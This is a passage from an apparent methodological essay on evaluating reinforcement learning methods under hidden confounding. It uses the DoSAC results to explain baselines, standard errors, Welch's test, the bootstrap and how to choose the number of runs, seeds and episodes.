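The rule for choosing actions from a policy can also affect the test score. Many policies give each possible action a probability, and the tester can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most likely action. In another game, Miner, the same trained networks scored 5.93 on new levels with sampling and 0.60 with the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. SAC and DoSAC also learn probabilistic policies, so a tester should choose the rule in advance and use it in all four cells.

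The DoSAC tables don't include a random policy as a baseline. It would have been most useful on noisy Ant, where the best return is 45.4 and most are below zero. The tester would have to measure it with the noise on, because the noise moves the motors whatever the policy does. Even then, a random policy is easy to beat, as Keshari acknowledges. The best constant action, or a policy trained without observations, would be a stricter baseline.

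The clean-trained policy's score shows how much performance there was to lose to confounding. The policy should use the same algorithm and training budget, and the tester should run it in both test conditions. Its score is not necessarily an upper limit, as the Walker2d results show. It can also be a poor reference if the algorithm learns badly. For example, clean-trained SAC scores 496.0 on Ant, about an eighth of what TD3 and ACE reach.

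A policy that sees U, often called an oracle, shows how much the hidden information can improve performance. In the two-armed game, a method that removed all the confounding bias would close only half the gap between the misled learner and the oracle. A tester who expected it to match the oracle would wrongly judge it a failure.

The remaining distance could be much larger in DoSAC's environments. A policy that saw each noise vector before acting could subtract it from its action and, within the limits of the motors, walk as if there were no noise. No policy can do that without seeing the noise, because each draw is independent of everything before it. A fairer upper limit for the noisy test would be the score of the best policy anyone can train with the same observations.

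### What gaps and ratios leave out

A policy can have a small generalisation gap because it performs badly in both test conditions. After noisy training, PPO returns −0.1 in DoSAC's clean Walker2d test and 0.9 in the noisy one. Its gap of 1.0 is tiny compared with DoSAC's, but the policy is useless. Similarly, DBC, which Ding and colleagues tested, scores 0.01 on Door in both the nominal and the shifted environment.

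*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a random policy will probably have no gap between its training and test performance. It recommends judging methods mainly by their test performance and using the gap as a secondary measure, for instance to separate methods with similar test scores. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reported that several methods that generate their own training levels had small gaps because they did poorly on both the training and test sets.

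Ratios built from gaps have the same weakness, and it is harder to notice, as two experiments in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) show. The first, Study A, uses CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The researchers added eight inputs that reveal the best action during training and turn into random noise at test time. StandardPPO receives all twelve inputs, while CausalPPO receives only the four real measurements of the cart and pole.

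| Version of the task | CausalPPO, training / test | StandardPPO, training / test | Gap reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 / 500 | 416 / 15 | 100% |
| Longer pole | 487 / 487 | 460 / 23 | 99.9% |
| Heavier pole | 346 / 347 | 490 / 14 | 99.8% |

The last column fits the formula

gap reduction = 1 − |gap of the new method| / |gap of the baseline|

With the heavier pole, CausalPPO's gap is −0.8 and StandardPPO's is 477 before rounding, which gives a gap reduction of 99.8%. This is almost the same as for the standard pole, even though CausalPPO's return has dropped from 500 to about 346. StandardPPO earns 490 in the training condition, so CausalPPO is 144 points worse while the extra inputs remain reliable. An agent that scored 14 in both conditions would have a gap reduction of 100%.

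The design also guarantees CausalPPO's lack of a gap between training and test scores. CausalPPO never receives the misleading inputs, so its training and test conditions are the same, and any difference between its two scores is chance. The experiment shows that ignoring a bad cue works if somebody has already identified which cue is bad. The informative comparison is between the test returns, where CausalPPO's advantage of 347 to 14 is clear without a ratio.

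Study B has a real hidden variable. At the start of each episode the environment sets U to 0 or 1, and U determines the best behaviour. The agent gets noisy hints about it along the way. Standard PPO makes no attempt to work out U, and the oracle knows it. CAE-PPO estimates U from the episode so far, using a classifier that learned from the true values during training. The researchers report how much of the distance between standard PPO and the oracle CAE-PPO makes up:

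gap closed = (new method − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

| Task | Gap closed | CAE-PPO | Oracle | Standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 104% | 99.4 | 98.9 | 86.7 |
| Harder bandit | 103% | 99.7 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| Blackjack | 103% | 99.2 | 98.7 | 78.3 |
| FrozenLake | 93% | 96.6 | 98.3 | 73.5 |

On average, CAE-PPO closes 101% of the gap, even though Da Costa Cunha and colleagues call the oracle an upper bound. The best policy for an agent that knows U is at least as good as the best policy for one that has to guess, because the first agent could ignore U and act like the second. But the oracle here is another trained network, and it may not have learned the best policy. Chance could also explain differences of about a point between averages over three to five training runs. In either case, the 101% is a reason to recheck the oracle, and is little evidence of how well CAE-PPO infers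 U.

The denominator also distorts the comparison between tasks. CAE-PPO beats the oracle by 0.5 points on the ordinary bandit and by 1.2 on the harder one, but the percentage is higher on the ordinary bandit because the oracle had a smaller lead there to begin with.

The same formula gives absurd results for DoSAC on the clean test, with noisy-trained SAC as the baseline and clean-trained SAC in place of the oracle. On Walker2d, DoSAC closes (3983.5 − 651.6) / (943.6 − 651.6) = 1141% of the gap. On Ant it closes −66%, because noisy-trained SAC scored higher than clean-trained SAC, which makes the denominator negative. DoSAC's average return was well above noisy-trained SAC's on both robots, but the percentages don't show this.

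## What a standard error over five runs can and cannot show

Each return in the DoSAC grid is an average over five training runs. Five new runs would have given a different average, so Vo and colleagues report a standard error beside each one. In the clean Ant test after noisy training, for example, DoSAC's return is 2252.3 ± 103.7 and SAC's is 1553.0 ± 162.7. Whether this difference shows that DoSAC performs better depends on what the ± figures measure.

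### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Suppose n training runs end with the scores x₁ to xₙ, and m is their average. The standard deviation s measures how far individual runs typically lie from the average:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − m)² / (n − 1) )

The standard error estimates how far the average itself may lie from its long-run value, the average over an unlimited number of runs:

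SE = s / √n

A 95% confidence interval is the range m ± t × SE, where the multiplier t depends on n. If someone repeated the whole experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run average.

The standard deviation measures how much runs differ from one another, so it settles at a fixed value as runs are added, while the standard error and the width of the confidence interval shrink towards zero. Any of the three can follow a ± sign, and they are easy to mistake for one another. With five runs, DoSAC's standard error of 103.7 corresponds to a standard deviation of 103.7 × √5 = 232, and SAC's 162.7 corresponds to 364. A reader who took the printed figures for standard deviations would think the runs agreed more than twice as closely as they did.

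### Why extra episodes are not extra runs

A tester can easily run a trained policy for thousands of episodes, but these aren't independent data points, because they all share the same network weights. If the training run that produced those weights went badly, every episode will reflect it.

Let σ_run be the standard deviation between the true average returns of different trained policies, and σ_ep the standard deviation between episodes of a single policy. With n runs and k independent episodes from each, the standard error of the overall average is

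√( σ_run² / n + σ_ep² / (nk) )

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term, the variance from episodes. With σ_run = 300, σ_ep = 500, five runs and 100 episodes per run, the standard error is √(18,000 + 500) = 136. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give √(300² + 500²) / √500 = 26, about a fifth of the correct figure. Even a million episodes per run would reduce the standard error only to 134.

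Researchers usually average the episodes first, so that each run contributes one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) scored every run by its average over 100 evaluation episodes. The same rule applies to language models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests models on 200 questions but treats each training seed, rather than each question, as a unit of replication.

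Episodes from one policy measure only how well that policy performs. That may be all an engineer needs to know before deploying it, but it is not enough to support a claim that one training method is better than another.

### How wide a five-run interval has to be

Many papers draw error bars of one standard error, and many others multiply the standard error by 1.96, the value for a 95% interval when the true standard deviation is known. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses 1.96 for its intervals across runs. But five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. When the five scores happen to lie close together, the estimate is too small and the interval too narrow.

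Student's t-distribution corrects for this if the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For five runs it gives these coverage rates:

| Interval | How often it contains the long-run average |
|---|---|
| m ± 1 × SE | 62.6% |
| m ± 1.96 × SE | 87.8% |
| m ± 2.776 × SE | 95% |

One-standard-error bars therefore miss the long-run average more than a third of the time. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, advise against reporting standard errors at all, arguing that they are just confidence intervals with a low, unstated confidence level. This is good advice for figures, where readers tend to take any shaded band for a 95% interval. In tables, the standard error is still useful if the number of runs is stated, because readers can compute their own intervals from it. All the calculations below depend on the standard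 errors that Vo and colleagues reported.

The standard deviation is even less certain than the average. For five normally distributed runs, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. DoSAC's estimated standard deviation of 232 on Ant is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 139 to 667, so five runs are poor evidence that one method is more stable than another.

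Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms on eight tasks, with 20 seeds each, in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robots with safety constraints. Averaged over the tasks, the 95% interval at five seeds extended 22% of the mean on either side. On two tasks the interval was wider at 20 seeds than at three, because the first three runs had agreed by chance, which could not be seen from the three-run interval.

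### Comparing two methods with Welch's test

The test of whether DoSAC beats SAC should use an interval for the difference between their averages. Welch's method computes one without assuming that both algorithms vary equally from run to run. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend it for reinforcement learning because that assumption rarely holds between different algorithms. It needs only the published averages and standard errors:

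SE_diff = √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

ν = (SE₁² + SE₂²)² / ( SE₁⁴/(n₁ − 1) + SE₂⁴/(n₂ − 1) )

The second quantity, ν, is the number of degrees of freedom, which determines the multiplier. With five runs per method, ν ranges from 8, when the two standard errors are equal, down to nearly 4, when one is much larger than the other.

The difference between DoSAC and SAC in the clean Ant test is 2252.3 − 1553.0 = 699.3. Its standard error is √(103.7² + 162.7²) = 192.9, and ν is 6.8, which gives a multiplier of 2.38. The interval is therefore 699 ± 459, or about 240 to 1158. Because it excludes zero, the five runs are good evidence that DoSAC's average is higher than SAC's on this task. They are much weaker evidence of how much higher, since the top of the interval is nearly five times the bottom.

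The table applies the same calculation to six of DoSAC's results. The first five rows are for noisy-trained policies and the last is for clean-trained ones.

| Task and test | DoSAC | Rival | Difference | SE of difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, clean | 2361.1 ± 127.0 | ACE, 1217.5 ± 91.2 | 1144 | 156 | 776 to 1511 |
| Ant, clean | 2252.3 ± 103.7 | SAC, 1553.0 ± 162.7 | 699 | 193 | 240 to 1158 |
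| Walker2d, clean | 3983.5 ± 173.1 | ACE, 3572.7 ± 215.5 | 411 | 276 | −232 to 1053 |
| LunarLander, clean | 282.2 ± 1.0 | SAC, 271.1 ± 5.9 | 11.1 | 6.0 | −5 to 27 |
| Ant, noisy | 45.4 ± 5.8 | SAC, 39.2 ± 6.7 | 6.2 | 8.9 | −14 to 27 |
| Humanoid, noisy | 301.5 ± 9.8 | SAC, 301.3 ± 8.7 | 0.2 | 13.1 | −30 to 31 |

DoSAC's strongest result is on Humanoid, where its average in the clean test is almost double that of its nearest rival and the interval is far from zero. Vo and colleagues describe DoSAC as "surpassing other methods by a substantial margin" in all four environments of the clean test. The data support that claim for Humanoid and Ant but not for Walker2d, where five runs are not enough to distinguish DoSAC from ACE.

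The most extreme case is the last row, the noisy Ant test, where DoSAC scores 301.5 and SAC scores 301.3. Vo and colleagues print DoSAC's score in bold as the best in its column, but the standard error of the difference is 65 times the difference. In the noisy Walker2d test after noisy training, where DoSAC leads ACE by 820.9 to 813.3, ACE's standard error alone is 88.1.

The claim that only DoSAC has significant positive returns on noisy Ant is also false if "significant" means statistically significant. The 95% intervals for average return there are 29 to 62 for DoSAC, 21 to 58 for SAC and 0.2 to 28.6 for ACE. All three are above zero, though ACE's only barely.

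### Overlapping bars mislead in both directions

Readers often compare two methods by checking whether their error bars overlap. The DoSAC results show this rule failing in both directions.

On Walker2d, the one-standard-error bars for DoSAC (3810 to 4157) and ACE (3357 to 3788) do not overlap, yet zero lies well inside the interval for the difference. On Ant, the interval for the difference between DoSAC and SAC excludes zero even though their separate 95% intervals (1964 to 2540 and 1101 to 2005) overlap. This can happen because standard errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than their plain sum. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend computing an interval for the difference whenever two intervals overlap.

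An interval that includes zero is not evidence that two methods are equal. The Walker2d interval is compatible with anything from ACE being 232 points better to DoSAC being 1053 points better. Agarwal and colleagues found that one Atari algorithm's improvement over another was not significant with 5 to 15 runs but became significant with more. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that detecting a gain of two percentage points would take about 100 runs per method, given the spread between its own runs.

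The chance of a false positive grows with the number of comparisons a paper makes. DoSAC's clean test compares it with six other methods on four tasks, which makes 24 comparisons. If there were no real differences, a 5% threshold would still produce 1.2 significant results on average. Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons.

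The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods really had the same average. For DoSAC against SAC in the clean Ant test, it is about 0.009. That is below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, the right threshold for someone who cares only about DoSAC against SAC on the four tasks, but above 0.05/24 = 0.0021, the threshold for the whole table. The p-value for Humanoid is below both thresholds.

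### The same algorithm can seem to beat itself

Concern about small numbers of runs in deep reinforcement learning goes back to Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They trained TRPO, a standard algorithm of the time, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varying only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016.

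It was an effective warning, but a single split can't show how often splits look lopsided. Ten runs can form two groups of five in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look lopsided in almost any set of runs.

In 2018, Colas and colleagues measured how often a statistical test falsely reports a difference between two groups of runs of the same algorithm. They began with a false alarm of their own, in which two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah differed with p = 0.031 even though both came from the same code for the DDPG algorithm. They then took 42 runs of one algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate was slightly more than 5% for Welch's test and about 10% for a test based on the bootstrap.

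So Welch's test is usable with five runs on data like these, and its main weakness is that it misses real differences. This is somewhat reassuring about the Ant and Humanoid results, though the reassurance depends on the shape of the score distribution.

### What five runs can show without assuming a bell curve

A permutation test does not require normally distributed scores. If the two methods have the same score distribution, the method labels are arbitrary, and every split of the ten scores into two groups of five was equally likely. The tester computes the difference in averages for every split and counts how many differences are at least as large as the observed one, in either direction.

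There are 252 ways to choose which five of the ten scores belong to the first method. In the most extreme case, every run of one method beats every run of the other. Only two of the 252 divisions are that extreme, one favouring each method, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252 = 0.008. With three runs per method, there are 20 divisions and the smallest p-value is 2/20 = 0.1, so this test can never reach the 5% level, however large the difference.

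In a paired design, each run of one method shares a seed with a run of the other, and the tester analyses the differences within pairs. If the methods are the same, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Five pairs give 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. Even if all five pairs favour the new method, the result is not significant at the 5% level. Six pairs that all favour it would give p = 2/64 = 0.031.

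Pairing runs by seed helps if the shared seed makes their scores similar, because the variation they share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Patterson and colleagues recommend pairing, and suggest separate seeds for the agent and the environment so that both methods meet the same starting states. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) pairs 50 seeds in this way. But sharing a seed may have little effect. Agarwal and colleagues trained one Atari algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found that the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because computations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. When the correlation is weak, pairing five runs loses degrees of freedom and does little to reduce the standard error.

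Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per method because they found too many false positives with fewer than five. A permutation test that counts every way of dividing the runs between the two methods can't exceed its nominal false-positive rate when both methods have the same score distribution, so the excess they saw in that case probably came from their implementation. The lower limits on p apply whatever caused the excess.

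Readers can't run either test on DoSAC's results because both require the individual scores, and the published tables give only an average and a standard error for each cell. Listing all five scores would have taken little more space.

### Skewed and two-peaked scores

Returns from repeated training runs often don't follow a bell curve. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with DQN on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. Most agents ended with a return near −450, and a smaller group near −250. The average was about −425, a return that few agents had. If every agent scored exactly −450 or −250, an average of −425 would mean that one in eight agents was in the better group, and about half of all sets of five runs would include no agent from that group (0.875⁵ = 0.51).

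Rare failures are more dangerous, because a few runs often miss them and make a method look better and steadier than it is. On another small task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of the DQN runs in the same study failed badly. At that rate, ten runs include no such failure about 60% of the time, and five runs include none 77% of the time. Patterson and colleagues show one set of ten lucky runs in which four types of confidence interval all missed the true average. The type that included it, based on a bound that assumes very little about the distribution, was so wide that they needed as many as 1,000 runs to tell DQN from another algorithm.

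Hidden confounding is a separate reason to expect two peaks in the results. In the two-armed game, learners near the switching threshold split between arm B (0.6 a round) and arm A (0.5). Suppose each learner has a one-in-five chance of choosing A because its log is misleading. The long-run average is then 0.58. But in about a third of five-learner experiments (0.8⁵ = 0.33), all five choose B, so the tester reports 0.60 with a standard error of zero and sees no harm from confounding.

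Skew can also make Welch's test unreliable. In the 2019 simulations, Colas and colleagues compared a bell-shaped distribution with a skewed one that had the same average and twice the standard deviation. The tests that compare averages had a false positive rate of about 10%, even with large samples.

### The bootstrap needs more than five runs

Researchers who don't want to assume a normal distribution often use the bootstrap. They draw five scores at random from the five observed ones, allowing repeats, and record the average. They repeat this thousands of times and use the range of the middle 95% of the averages as the interval.

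The bootstrap treats the observed scores as representative of all possible runs, and five scores rarely are. Resampling cannot produce a failure that did not occur in the original five runs. The interval is also too narrow. The spread of the resampled averages is √(4/5) = 0.89 times the standard error, so a 95% bootstrap interval extends about 1.96 × 0.89 = 1.75 standard errors on either side of the mean, while the t-distribution requires 2.776. For normally distributed scores, an interval of that width covers the long-run average about 85% of the time.

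Published advice on the minimum number of runs varies. Colas and colleagues recommended at least 20 in 2018 and at least 50 in 2019. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for a single Atari game needed at least 20 to 30 runs to come close to 95% coverage, and that many games still fell short at 30. Patterson and colleagues use the bootstrap by default but consider five runs insufficient for strong claims in almost all cases. These recommendations don't conflict much. The bootstrap is a reasonable choice with 50 runs, but the t interval is safer with five because it is wider, though no method can make up for having so few runs.

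### Pooling tasks and the interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues looked for a way to learn more from a few runs by combining results across tasks. Their case study used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent has only two to three hours of play to learn each game. Papers on it usually reported results from three to ten runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained several published algorithms 100 times on every game, which took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of processor time. They could then draw small sets of runs from the 100 and see how much a typical paper's main result depended on luck.

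Results depended heavily on luck. The median score across games, the usual headline number, was still substantially uncertain with 50 runs. In one test, an algorithm was compared with a copy of itself whose scores had been artificially raised. Using the median, it took 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to detect a 10% one. Some published rankings also looked doubtful. An algorithm called DER had seemed worse than one called OTR, but results from 100 runs suggested that DER may be better. On a set of robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their inventors claimed to have improved on.

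Two of their remedies have become widely known. One is the stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each task and computes a single score for the whole benchmark. Its intervals had close to 95% coverage with ten runs per game on 26 games, which gives 260 scores to resample, but were still too narrow with three runs per game.

To calculate the interquartile mean, the tester pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the highest and lowest quarters, and averages the rest. One game with a very high score can't dominate the result the way it can dominate an ordinary average. The interquartile mean also varies less between sets of runs than the median does, because it uses half the scores instead of only the middle one or two.

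Pooling the five runs on each of DoSAC's four tasks would give 20 scores per method, though four tasks is still a small number. A tester would first have to put the scores on a common scale, because returns range from hundreds on LunarLander to thousands on Walker2d.

The interquartile mean is also a risky choice for a test of confounding. Patterson and colleagues object that the lowest quarter of runs, which it discards, may be the part that matters. In almost every environment they tried, a few DQN agents failed catastrophically, and trimming hides them. In the two-armed game, if 20 learners out of 100 choose the wrong arm, all 20 fall in the discarded quarter, and the interquartile mean is 0.60, the same as if confounding had misled none of them. The interquartile mean works best for its original purpose, summarising many tasks of very different difficulty. For a single confounded task,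 a plot of every run's score is more informative.

### What lies outside the error bar

A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if someone ran the same code on the same task with new random numbers. Whatever stays fixed across the runs contributes nothing to it.

A standard error over five runs does not show how much the results depend on the choice of tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues resampled the games as well as the runs on a larger Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider. DoSAC's interval of 240 to 1158 applies to Ant, and the result could be different on a fifth robot.

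A standard error over runs also doesn't show how much a result depends on tuning. Patterson and colleagues compared a simple learner of their own with a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander. The DQN did much worse at first, but improved greatly when they retuned its settings. Running the untuned version with more seeds would only have made the wrong conclusion look firmer. Henderson and colleagues found that PPO scored 2790 ± 62 on a hopping robot with one size of policy network and 61 ± 33 with a larger one.

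In the DoSAC paper, Vo and colleagues gave all the methods the same network architecture, but this doesn't ensure that the baselines were equally well tuned. Their PPO had an average return of −1.6 ± 0.6 on Walker2d with clean training and testing, while Henderson and colleagues got an average of 2926 from PPO on an early version of the same task. The versions may differ, but a gap that large suggests a problem with the settings or the code. The standard error of 0.6 shows only that the runs had similar returns, so it can't rule out a problem that affected all of them.

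Different implementations of the same algorithm can score very differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah, with the same network size and five runs each, and got scores of 1939 ± 140, 834 ± 317 and 205 ± 256. In the DoSAC experiments, the ACE baseline used its inventors' code, while the other baselines followed the public library CleanRL. A difference between DoSAC and ACE could therefore be partly due to their implementations.

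The standard error also cannot show whether the confounder was built correctly. The noise in DoSAC's environments appears to be only a disturbance. If so, the 699-point lead on Ant was measured after training with motor noise. Five hundred runs would cut the standard error of that lead to about a tenth of its present size, but they would not make the lead better evidence about confounding.

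## Deciding how many runs, episodes and checkpoints to use

Five runs per method were too few to separate DoSAC from ACE in the clean Walker2d test. The number needed depends on the size of the difference the tester wants to detect and on how much scores vary between runs.

### The planning formula

Suppose the true difference between two methods' averages is Δ, and their scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ across runs. With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference is √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the observed gap to pass that line 80% of the time, the true gap must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. Setting Δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

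n = (1.96 + 0.84)² (s₁² + s₂²) / Δ²

The 80% is the power of the test, the probability that it detects a real difference of size Δ. On Walker2d, the published standard errors correspond to standard deviations of about 387 for DoSAC and 482 for ACE, and the gap is 411:

n = 7.84 × (387² + 482²) / 411² ≈ 18 runs per method

Allowing for the t-distribution adds about one more run per method. With five runs per method, the original experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true lead of 411 points.

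### Why the pilot's gap is an unsafe target

Eighteen runs are enough only if the true gap is at least 411, and the 95% interval for that gap ran from −232 to 1053. With the same spread between runs, other gaps require very different numbers:

| True lead of DoSAC over ACE | Runs per method for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 100 | 300 |
| 200 | 75 |
| 357 (10% of ACE's return) | 24 |
| 411 (the observed lead) | 18 |
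| 800 | 5 |

Planning around an observed gap also tends to produce studies with too few runs. Researchers are more likely to follow up a promising pilot than a disappointing one, and a pilot can look promising partly through luck, so the gaps used for planning are too large on average. If DoSAC's true lead were 200, a study with 18 runs per method would detect it only 28% of the time.

Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends a pilot of about ten runs, but uses it only to estimate the spread. Δ is then the smallest improvement that would matter. If a tester decided that a lead of less than 10% of ACE's return would not justify switching algorithms, they would need 24 runs for Walker2d.

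The spread of scores is also uncertain after five runs per method. If DoSAC and ACE have the same true standard deviation, their ten scores only narrow the true variance to between 0.46 and 3.7 times its estimate. The number of runs needed, estimated at 18, could therefore be anywhere from about 8 to 65.

Correcting for all 24 comparisons in DoSAC's clean test means replacing 1.96 with 3.08, which raises the number of runs needed from 18 to 35. Showing that two methods perform equally well also takes more runs. Krishnamachari recommends choosing a margin in advance and checking that the whole 95% interval lies within it. If the methods really are equal, 24 runs per method give an 80% chance of passing this check with a margin of 411 points.

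### What happened when researchers added runs

In CRAX, the 95% intervals that Tomilin and colleagues computed had an average half-width of about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. They considered the gains after five runs small and used ten for most of their results.

Whether the gains from adding runs are small depends on the claim being tested. DoSAC's lead on Walker2d is 11.5% of ACE's return, so a half-width of 22% would be too wide to confirm it. For normally distributed scores, going from five runs to twenty still cuts the half-width by more than half, from 1.24 standard deviations to 0.47. At ten runs it is 0.72.

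The number of runs needed also varied greatly between tasks. With ten runs, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. Even with 20 runs, Tomilin and colleagues found intervals of about 30% on the hardest tasks, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

Point Push was also one of the two tasks with a misleadingly narrow interval at three runs. Anyone who planned to stop once the interval looked narrow would have stopped at three, which is a good reason to fix the number of runs in advance.

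Nugent and Deng (2026) had a similar problem with vision networks in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*. They compared Simple-PAT, which trains a network on the hardest images a search can find, with four other training methods. They scored each trained network by the worst error a much larger search could find. On a task of estimating a surface's angles, Simple-PAT averaged 27° over five runs, against 37° for the best alternative. Four of the five runs scored between 19° and 28°, but the fifth scored 44°, and three of the four comparisons were not significant.

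To estimate the test's power, Nugent and Deng divided each method's five scores by their geometric mean, randomly resampled the results, and multiplied the rival's errors by 1.5. Across 4,000 simulated experiments, the test detected this difference 33% of the time with five runs, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. These figures are rough because the simulation had only five scores per method, and the factor of 1.5 is close to the ratios already observed.

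A replication with fifteen runs supported the original result. Simple-PAT's advantage over the best alternative was 1.35-fold, compared with 1.40-fold in the first study, and all four comparisons were significant. Two of the fifteen runs had errors above 40°, so the failure seen in the first study's bad run does recur.

Nugent and Deng reported the replication separately from the original five runs. Adding runs and retesting until the result is significant would be much less reliable. If two methods were identical, a tester who checked after 5, 10 and 15 runs and stopped at the first significant result would report a difference about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

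### Runs, maps and episodes

A score depends on the test situations and on chance within each episode, as well as on the training run, so more training runs are not always the best use of computing time. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured these sources of variation separately in a small grid world, where an agent that sees only the cells in front of it has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. An LSTM, a type of network with memory, succeeded in 84.0% of test episodes, and a smaller network without memory succeeded in 58.9%.

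Reveron-Fonseca trained each network 30 times and tested every trained policy on the same 64 maps. Each policy then played every map three more times with new random numbers for its choice of actions. The analysis splits the result of run s on map m in replay r into five parts:

y_smr = μ + a_s + b_m + (ab)_sm + e_smr

Here μ is the overall average, a_s is how much better or worse run s is than other runs, and b_m is how easy map m is for everyone. The term (ab)_sm covers cases where a particular run does unusually well or badly on a particular map, and e_smr is chance during the replay. With n_s runs, n_m maps and n_r plays of each map, the variance of the average score is

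σ²_run / n_s + σ²_run×map / (n_s n_m) + σ²_chance / (n_s n_m n_r) + σ²_map / n_m

The last term applies only to claims about maps outside the test set. If two methods are tested on the same maps and the claim concerns only those maps, the maps' general difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

For the network without memory, the four variances are 0.0032, 0.0184, 0.1313 and 0.0911, in the order they appear in the formula. The standard errors below are calculated from these variances. The last three designs each use four times as many test episodes as the first.

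| Design | Standard error, these maps only | Standard error, new maps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 64 maps, 1 play each | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 20 runs, 64 maps, 1 play each | 1.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 runs, 256 maps, 1 play each | 2.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 5 runs, 64 maps, 4 plays each | 2.8 points | 4.7 points |

Extra runs help most when the claim is about a fixed set of maps. When the claim is about new maps, extra maps help more, because with 64 maps the standard error can't fall below 3.8 points, however many runs are added. Replaying the same maps reduces only the chance term.

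DoSAC's robot tasks have no maps, so the formula reduces to the two-term version for runs and episodes in the previous section. Some confounded tasks have an equivalent of maps. In Lu and colleagues' Pendulum benchmark, the hidden variable keeps one value for a whole sequence, and that value can make the sequence easy or hard. In such a task, a tester should give every policy the same mix of hidden values.

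The best number of episodes per run also depends on cost. If training one policy costs C and testing it for one episode costs c, the most precise result for a fixed budget comes from

k = (σ_ep / σ_run) × √(C / c)

episodes per run. In the earlier example, σ_run was 300 and σ_ep was 500. If training takes 2 million steps and an episode takes 1,000, and every step costs the same, k is about 75. Beyond that, the computing time is better spent on another training run.

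Reveron-Fonseca calculates that 11 paired runs would detect a true gap of 10 percentage points between the two networks in the grid world with 80% power, and that 43 would detect a 5-point gap. Playing each map three times instead of once would reduce the 43 to 36, because most of the variation comes from real differences between runs. The same calculation gives only three runs for a 20-point gap, but it relies on a normal approximation that fails with so few runs. With three pairs, a t-test requires the average gap to be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero, and its power would be a little under 40%.

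### Yes/no verdicts waste information

Researchers sometimes summarise a learning curve by whether the agent "acquired" the task. Reveron-Fonseca's rule counts a task as acquired if the agent reached at least 75% success in two consecutive checks of 32 episodes each. About 76% of the variation in this result was evaluation noise. When the same saved networks played the episodes again with new random numbers, the result changed for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs.

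Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 paired runs, or 46 if each run is evaluated three times. So many are needed because a policy whose true success rate is close to the 75% threshold can pass or fail by luck. Both numbers are uncertain, because the interval for the real variation between runs includes zero.

A yes/no outcome is safer when the tester can read it directly from the policy. In the two-armed game, the tester can check whether a learner prefers arm A without running any episodes. Estimating the share of misled learners still takes many training runs, but evaluation noise does not add to the uncertainty.

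### When pairing helps

The planning formula for paired runs includes the correlation ρ between the two methods' scores on the same seed:

n = 7.84 × (s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / Δ²

A correlation of 0.5 between paired results would cut the Walker2d requirement from 18 runs per method to about 9 pairs, while no correlation would leave it at 18. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) describes such gains, but only in one economic simulator, where a shared seed gives the alternatives the same initial conditions and random shocks.

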